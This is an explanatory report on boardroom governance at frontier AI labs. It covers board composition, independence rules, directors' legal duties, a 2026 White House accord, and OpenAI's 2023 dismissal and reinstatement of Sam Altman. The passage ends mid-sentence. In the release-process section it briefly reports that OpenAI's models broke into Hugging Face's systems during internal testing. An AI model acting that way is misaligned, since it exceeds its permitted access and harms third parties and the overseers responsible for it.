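# Boards of directors at frontier AI labs: who sits on them, and whether it affects decisions to delay or withhold models

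## How a lab's board gets its members and what it can stop

A board of directors is the group that holds final legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves acts that are hard to undo, such as a merger, a large issue of new shares or a change to the company's charter. It oversees the rest of the business through small committees and a handful of meetings a year, but does not run it. At a frontier AI lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability), employees build the model and test it for dangerous abilities, and managers choose the launch date.

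Directors can stop a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts managers under the board's direction. A majority of directors can therefore order a delay and replace a chief executive who ignores the order, even without a special safety committee. Labs differ in how much directors learn before a model is released and in who can replace them if they object. Both differences can affect release restraint, which means a decision to delay, limit, withhold or withdraw a model, or to pause its training, for safety reasons.

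### Four ways to fill the seats

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that sits above OpenAI's business, elect their own successors, as the boards of many charities do, and shareholders have no vote. The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the business in which investors hold shares. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, puts the Foundation's stake in the Group at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and writes that the Foundation ceded 74% of control. This confuses ownership with control. The Foundation's right to appoint directors is separate from the size of its stake, so 26% is a poor guide to its say over the board. A weakness of boards that elect their own members is that outsiders cannot vote out directors who do the job badly, and whichever group holds the majority after a dispute picks the new members.

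At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no equity in the company but hold one special share that lets them do this, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can replace directors, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

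Founders control who sits on the board at Meta and at xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each hold shares with extra votes, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined. A director can oppose the founder over a model, but she keeps her seat only as long as he wants her on the board.

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is a division of Google and has no outside shareholders to elect directors. The directors of its parent company, Alphabet, have authority over its models. They also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud business, so they have to fit any discussion of a worrying test result into an agenda that covers all of these.

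### Who counts as independent

Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors. For a director to count as independent on Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company's board must conclude that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. Nasdaq also rules out anyone the company employed in the past three years, anyone with a close relative among its executives, and anyone it paid more than $120,000 in a year for work other than board service. The rules also exclude a director who runs or controls another business if payments between that business and the company exceed 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.

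For a frontier lab, 5% of revenue is a lot of money. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, and 5% of that is about $1.66 billion. The head of a company that spent $1 billion on Claude in that time could therefore join the board as an independent director, if the other directors saw no problem.

Investors can also count as independent, since owning shares alone does not disqualify a director under Nasdaq's rules, although audit committee members face a stricter rule. The fixed exclusions do not cover friendship with the chief executive, so it falls under the general test, which directors apply to one another.

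Controlled companies, in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, are exempt from much of this. They need neither an independent majority nor an independent nominating committee (the committee that proposes candidates for the board). Anthropic qualifies because of its trust. According to a Reuters report on KSL, it uses the exemption in part to give a seat on the nominating committee to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. So the word "independent" in a company's filings is decent evidence about a director's employment and payments, but weak evidence about whether that director would stand up to the chief executive over a launch.

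### What directors owe, and to whom

The directors of an ordinary company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The board can therefore lawfully hold back a dangerous model, as long as it can connect the delay to the company's long-run value. This is rarely difficult, because a bad release can bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation.

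A nonprofit's directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to its mission. Gioino notes that they cannot take a share of its earnings. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the state attorney general is the main enforcer of these duties.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's prospectus lists the same three considerations. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a cost to near-term shareholder value.

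Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". That looks too strong. OpenAI Group is also a PBC, and the Delaware statute protects almost any balance of interests that informed and unconflicted directors choose. A board that weighed those interests would be protected whether it chose speed or delay. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance. Members of the public cannot, even if the company's conduct harms them.

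The duty to monitor legal compliance comes closer to compelling directors to act. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company and illegal payments to doctors for referrals, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to maintain a system for reporting legal problems to them. Later courts said directors are liable if they made no effort to have such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for two decades most of these suits failed before trial.

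*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known suit that survived. The defendants were managers and directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products carried listeria, a bacterium that killed three people in a 2015 outbreak. The complaint alleged that managers had received reports of contamination for years, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule that such reports must reach the directors. The lower court dismissed the case, partly because the company had safety manuals and underwent government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that managers' compliance work could not replace a board-level system for monitoring it. The court decided only that the suit could proceed, and the parties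 later settled.

The same judgment also considered whether friendship can compromise a director's independence. One director had spent his career at Blue Bell under the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to get a college building named after the director. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. This inquiry goes further than the exchange's list of exclusions, but a court makes it only after something has gone wrong and somebody has sued.

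Model safety seems mission critical to a frontier lab, much as food safety is to an ice cream maker, and after *Marchand* a lab's directors would be unwise to have no regular process for it. How far their duty extends beyond that is less clear. Ice cream makers work under detailed food-safety law, and Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors to account for ignoring breaches of law than for misjudging a business risk. A lab that releases a hazardous model may break no law. The duty is also only to have a system and heed it in good faith. Directors who receive the test results, discuss them honestly and approve the launch have probably met it, even if the launch turns out badly.

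### From test results to launch

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, went through the usual steps in 2024. The first is the lab's safety framework, a written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. OpenAI's framework at the time rated models from low to critical in four categories of risk, and it allowed release only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. A board can intervene most easily at this stage, by insisting on a strict threshold before there is a finished product and a launch date to give up. Anthropic's 2023 framework, for instance, required the board's approval for any change to the policy.

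Staff then tested o1-preview and rated it medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomous action. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed such ratings and made a recommendation to management, which made the decision. Directors have no part in these steps. If staff dispute a rating or cut a test short, the board finds out only if somebody reports it.

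The board's Safety and Security Committee then reviewed the evaluation results before the launch, Quartz reported, citing the company. Days afterwards, OpenAI set out the committee's powers in a blog post, quoted in a copy of a Verge article, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

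The committee's power to delay is only as useful as that briefing, which comes from company leaders who have usually settled on a launch by then. The committee would need to know what the tests found, how far the results were from the threshold, and whether anyone in the internal group disagreed, and it would need to hear this while a delay was still practical. A promise to brief the committee on "major" releases doesn't guarantee any of this, and someone still has to decide which releases are major.

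An internal audit team could give directors a second source of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers a team of employees, outside specialists or both that would check the company's own controls. The subjects it lists for audit include board oversight, safety committees, release gates and the escalation of concerns. Internal auditors in other industries commonly report to a committee of the board as well as to management. If a lab's auditors did the same, its directors would no longer depend wholly on the people whose decision they are reviewing.

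After launch, a board can still order managers to restrict or withdraw a model if it hears about incidents. But a review process that ends in a release decision doesn't help when a model does damage before then. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that, during internal testing, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Directors who first hear of a model in the week before its launch would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

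### What outside rules ask of lab boards

Binding rules on frontier AI contain little about boards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a series of US state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. These duties fall on the company, and directors are responsible for them only through their general duty of oversight. The law firm also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress with provisions on corporate governance, and a recommendation that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of listed companies, require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further by having signatories assign oversight of the gravest risks to a board committee or another independent body, but signing is voluntary.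 Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* proposes requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, includes a voluntary version of that committee. President Trump signed the one-page text with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

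The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess the same controls. Each company will also designate "an independent committee of the board of directors", which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and is to ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

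On paper, this is the reporting line that Blue Bell's board lacked. Because the monitoring starts in training, reports could reach directors well before a release decision. But the page doesn't define "independent", so a company could presumably apply the exchange's test or a looser one of its own. It also gives the committee no express power to delay a model, only the task of seeing that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, which will make companies' audits hard to compare.

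The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism. On the day of the accord, a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, and he replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams.

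CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord after meeting the companies on 3 December 2026. The companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and would "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Although the accord is voluntary, those meetings may have legal consequences for directors. Once the committee's papers include an auditor's warning, its members can no longer claim they did not know about it. If the warning concerns a breach of law, consciously ignoring it is the conduct for which *Caremark* makes directors liable.

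## OpenAI in November 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board. The evidence only partly supports the episode's reputation as a safety-minded board's attempt to slow a lab down. That reputation arose because some of the directors who voted against Altman have since accused him of misleading them about model launches. The evidence shows much more clearly that directors with full legal power over a lab can still lose a dispute with its chief executive.

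### A board that had shrunk to six

In 2023 the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business outright. The business's investors, the largest of which was Microsoft, had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Natasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined that board in 2018, testified years later that she had seen it as "structured to resist pressure from investors". She added that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

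The board began the year with nine members. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left because his investments in other AI companies could conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. All three came from outside the company, so their departures left outsiders with three of the six remaining seats, down from six of nine.

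The remaining outsiders were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The employees were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. A majority was four votes, so the three outsiders needed one more to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

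A full board might have reached the same decision with less drama, or might never have reached it, because outside directors don't vote as a bloc. Zilis, for example, texted Altman her support after his dismissal, according to The Verge's coverage of the later trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

### Four disputed releases

The directors' complaints about releases concern ChatGPT, a set of features for GPT-4, a test in India and GPT-4 Turbo. The directors objected that they were not informed, or were misinformed, about a launch or its safety review. None of these cases involved managers ignoring a board order to delay.

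OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a podcast interview that the directors had no advance notice and found out on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in 2026, testifying that it had not surprised her because she was used to a board that knew little, and that she took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors do their job. Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about it (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis works for Musk, who was suing Altman, and has four children with him. Her testimony alone would therefore be weak evidence, but it matches what Toner had said two years earlier.

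OpenAI answers that ChatGPT was a small launch. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that it began as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable point about danger, since developers could already use much the same system, but it does not contradict Toner. She also said in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that in the months after the launch many companies, including Google, skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product. If she is right, a launch can raise risks across the industry even when the model behind it is old.

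The next two disputes involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft staff whose job was to review models and features before release. It was separate from the board of directors. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which the directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman told them the committee had approved all three. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one.

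Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the safety committee had approved it. According to Hagey, an employee stopped one of the outside directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the missed review, which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned in the meeting. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After Kevin Roose of The New York Times published the allegation in June 2024, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the committee had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI told Roose in general terms that it was proud of its safety record.

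GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, came out on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the dismissal. Hagey writes that Altman had told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department saw no need for the safety committee to review it. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a similar accusation: that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, responded that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid expert and was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman made a false report.

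OpenAI has answered the charges about safety reviews mostly by pointing to a law firm's inquiry. When Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, OpenAI directed PYMNTS to an earlier statement in which Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He noted that the inquiry had found no safety motive behind the dismissal and that nearly all the staff had wanted Altman back. None of this addresses whether Altman misreported the reviews. Altman has rejected the broader charge of dishonesty, testifying in court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

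The evidence is strongest for ChatGPT, where OpenAI disputes the importance of the launch but not the board's lack of notice, and for India, where Microsoft conceded that the review was missed. The other two episodes rest on accounts from people who had fallen out with Altman or had reason to distrust him. It is also unclear how much safety was at stake in any of the four, because a completed review might have caught very little. Toner herself testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety committee's methods became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

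### A paper about restraint, and a fight over a seat

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. Its main idea was the costly signal. Anyone can promise caution, so a promise becomes credible when keeping it requires a sacrifice that an insincere company would be unwilling to make.

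One of their case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They credited OpenAI for publishing a long document on GPT-4's risks with the model, but argued that the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it by pushing competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back Claude until another company released a comparable product. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", and was believable because Anthropic gave up an early lead. A sitting OpenAI director had therefore co-written a paper that credited a competitor with more restraint in releasing models.

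The New York Times reported that November that Altman had complained to Toner that the paper was harmful to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman then tried to get her off the board and, she says, lied to other directors in the process, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. In Hagey's account, Altman let Sutskever believe that McCauley wanted Toner to go, and McCauley said she had never expressed that view. In The New Yorker in December 2023, Charles Duhigg cited a person familiar with Altman's side, who said Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

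Toner's seat mattered because so few directors were left. Without her, the three employees on the board would have outnumbered the two outsiders and could have chosen the next directors. The writer Gwern made this point in a comment reposted by Willison (2023), arguing that Altman could have used the temporary majority to appoint allies and make it permanent. Gwern was inferring Altman's motive, and the plan would also have required the vote of Sutskever, who was by then assembling a case against Altman.

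### How the case against Altman reached the board

Concerns from inside the company prompted the vote. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. He had been considering Altman's removal for about a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner said in an interview that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman and described "psychological abuse" (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*).

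Sutskever then wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo, built largely on screenshots of messages. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another, which Sutskever said was reducing trust and productivity at the company. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi reports, citing a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, that Sutskever sent his material as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Much of the documentation came from Murati. The directors had evidence from two of the company's most senior people, but had received it in confidence, which caused them trouble within days.

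One of the board's older grievances was unrelated to releasing models. Toner says Altman never told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name for speed and meant the arrangement to be temporary.

### Five days

On Friday 17 November the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. According to Lopatto (2026), he recalled replying, "this is a terrible way to execute it", and being told that it was too late to stop. The directors also removed Brockman from the board and offered to keep him as president, but he resigned that evening. They made Murati interim chief executive and gave Microsoft almost no warning. In a public post, they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that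 this hindered their oversight, but they gave no example.

Altman set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to the New Yorker investigation. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or its safety practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.

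On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, partly over who would sit on a new board, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman out of the company unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Shear wrote that he had asked about the board's reasons before taking the job, and that they did not include any specific disagreement over safety.

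Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would rejoin the board for the time being. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave, D'Angelo would stay, and Taylor and Summers would join him. The new board would commission an independent review.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors who dismissed Altman never lost their legal majority. After Altman and Brockman left the board, four directors remained, and when Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors could still outvote him. They could have refused to resign, and investors could not vote them out. They settled because almost all of the company's employees were about to leave.

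Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable. Few people resign in protest, which normally means losing their income, but the letter's signatories had been assured that Microsoft had jobs for all of them. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, so a large part of the lab could have carried on under a new owner without a nonprofit controlling it. Robertson and colleagues reported Zilis's testimony that Nadella described Microsoft at the time as being "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

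Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. This gave many of the staff a chance to sell shares for cash, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is impossible to tell from the letter how many people signed for this reason, how many out of loyalty to Altman and how many because everyone around them was signing. Nor is the letter evidence that the signers thought Altman was honest. Murati testified that he was at times deceptive with her, yet she wanted him to remain because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he backed the reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed.

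The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Nadella testified that he never got clarity about the lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, a copy of a WIRED report. One reason for the silence, in Hagey's account, is that the directors felt they could not reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati, who was by then among those demanding an explanation. Naming the missed safety reviews might have won over some employees, but it might equally have started an argument over each example, on a weekend when Altman's supporters were far better organised.

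A company lawyer added to the pressure by arguing that the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner described this approach to The Wall Street Journal as an "intimidation tactic". Toner answered the lawyer that allowing the company to collapse could be consistent with the mission. Her reply made her notorious. It is a defensible statement of a nonprofit director's duty to the mission, but it was a poor thing to tell people whose jobs and savings were in the company.

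### What WilmerHale found

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to conduct the review. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of about a page and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The law firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the process, saying the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

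The lawyers also made a finding that gets less attention, which is that the board's public post, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately gave its decision and reasons. The summary therefore supports the directors' account of their own motives. It does not establish whether they were right about him, and it contains nothing about what he had told them on safety reviews. The conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal" only weakly exonerates him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct much less serious than that which would require dismissal.

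The special committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. They decided how much of the findings the public would see, but how they got their seats is not evidence that they shaped those findings. Zilis testified that her greatest worry about the episode was that, in her view, the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

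### What the witnesses said under oath

Much more came out through *Musk v. Altman*, which was tried in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He sought the removal of both men and $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. His lawyers used the events of 2023 to argue that the nonprofit's oversight had failed.

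Toner's account of the motive fits WilmerHale's. She testified that there was no single cause; the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley grouped the board's concerns similarly, into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. But she connected this to safety more directly than WilmerHale's review did. She said the directors increasingly doubted that they had real oversight of the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

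Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). His stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), so he has more reason than most to protect the company's reputation. His testimony is more credible because it could hurt Altman and so went against that interest.

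In her testimony, Murati criticized both Altman and the board. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he undermined her in her job. She said some of his habits, such as telling people what they wanted to hear, continued after his return. She also said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Murati now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, but her criticism of the board's process matches WilmerHale's.

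Altman answered "I believe so" when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his board, and no court has ruled on that question. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment had a three-year time limit (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed them, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public,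 2026). The verdict form covered only the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Releases or candour?

WilmerHale and the directors agree on the reason for the dismissal, despite their public quarrel. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that it was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, as The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reported. WilmerHale's review reached the same conclusion three months later, and Lightcap and Shear had each told the public or the staff something similar during the five days. This is probably the true reason, since both the people who voted for the dismissal and the people who reversed it gave it.

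The main issue was Altman's lack of candour with the directors, rather than safety itself, though some of the examples involved model releases. Little in the testimony suggests that the directors would have dismissed him if he had told them about every launch and every missed review, and then released the same models on the same dates. If he had misled them only about the startup fund, Toner's seat and his dealings with executives, most of Sutskever's memo would still have stood, and probably most of the case for removal.

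Those examples were still important, because the directors were there to make sure that the business served the mission, and for a lab much of that is deciding whether a model is ready. A director can't make that decision if she can't rely on what the chief executive tells her about a safety review, even if the model is harmless. WilmerHale's list of things the dismissal was not about makes trust and safety look more separate than they were.

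The case is weaker evidence about whether boards restrain releases than its fame suggests. The directors did not delay, limit or withdraw a model, and there is no sign that they were about to. Nobody can say whether they would have been stricter about launches than another board, because they often learned of problems too late to act. They did show that three outsiders and one uneasy employee would dismiss a chief executive for withholding information from them, though they had no plan for what came after.

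Toner said on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 that she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She now puts less weight on Altman's character. She said it is a bad situation if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and she argued for different structures and for giving more people a say. Earlier that year she told SRF that labs should have to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and should let independent auditors check their claims. Both measures would supply information that the 2023 board had to get from Altman or from a chance meeting in a hallway.

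She doesn't think managers always choose speed. When OpenAI delayed its latest model over safety concerns in September 2026, she called the delay "a good decision on their part" in an interview published by WBOI as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she doubted whether companies "locked in a race" would weigh the risks as the public would want once a competitor was close behind.

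## OpenAI's replacement board, 2023 to 2025

The November 2023 settlement left OpenAI's nonprofit with three directors: Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. By January 2025 the board had ten members. Most of the new directors had run large companies, public agencies or investment firms, and until August 2024 none specialized in AI safety. During the same period OpenAI spent less time on safety tests and closed two safety teams. The new board may have made these changes easier, but the old board had also overseen hurried launches, and OpenAI's competitors were speeding up too.

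### Who left and who joined

| Date | Change | Background and stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Altman and Greg Brockman leave | The other four directors removed them |
| November 2023 | Helen Toner, Natasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever leave | A term of the settlement |
| November 2023 | Taylor (as chair) and Summers join | A former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and a former US Treasury secretary; also a term of the settlement |
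| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Altman returns | A former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the grocery company Instacart; Taylor said they would help the board oversee OpenAI's growth and pursue its mission |
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | A retired general who had led the National Security Agency; OpenAI cited his knowledge of cybersecurity |
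| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | A computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; OpenAI cited his work on AI safety |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | The founder of an infrastructure investment firm owned by BlackRock; OpenAI cited his experience in finance and infrastructure |
| 2025 | Simo leaves | She became head of OpenAI's applications business |
| 19 November 2025 | Summers leaves | He resigned after Congress published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein |

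D'Angelo is the only director who served throughout this period. When Altman rejoined in March 2024, the board issued a new conflict-of-interest policy, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman Returns to Board After Investigation*.

OpenAI also promised Microsoft a non-voting board seat after the settlement, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reported. As an observer, Microsoft could attend meetings and read board papers, so another decision like Altman's dismissal would not have taken it by surprise. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that it could step back. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, and the seat could be used as evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. OpenAI then ended all observer seats, including one it had reportedly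 planned for Apple, and said it would brief its main partners and investors in regular meetings.

Microsoft's seat probably mattered little to decisions about models. The company had no seat in November 2023, when its job offers helped defeat the board, and it kept its computing contracts and share of the profits after giving up the seat in July 2024.

### How losing a dispute can change a board

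Altman could not appoint the new directors himself, but he had influence over the choice because employees and investors wanted him back and he could refuse to return under directors he distrusted. In a 2024 court complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft’s Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, Elon Musk alleged that the replacements were "compliant allies handpicked by Altman and blessed by Microsoft". No court has found this to be true, and the facts only partly support it. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, so the outgoing directors had to agree to Taylor and Summers. They also kept D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it. Altman had no vote when the three-member board chose Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo, but he did when Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi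 joined.

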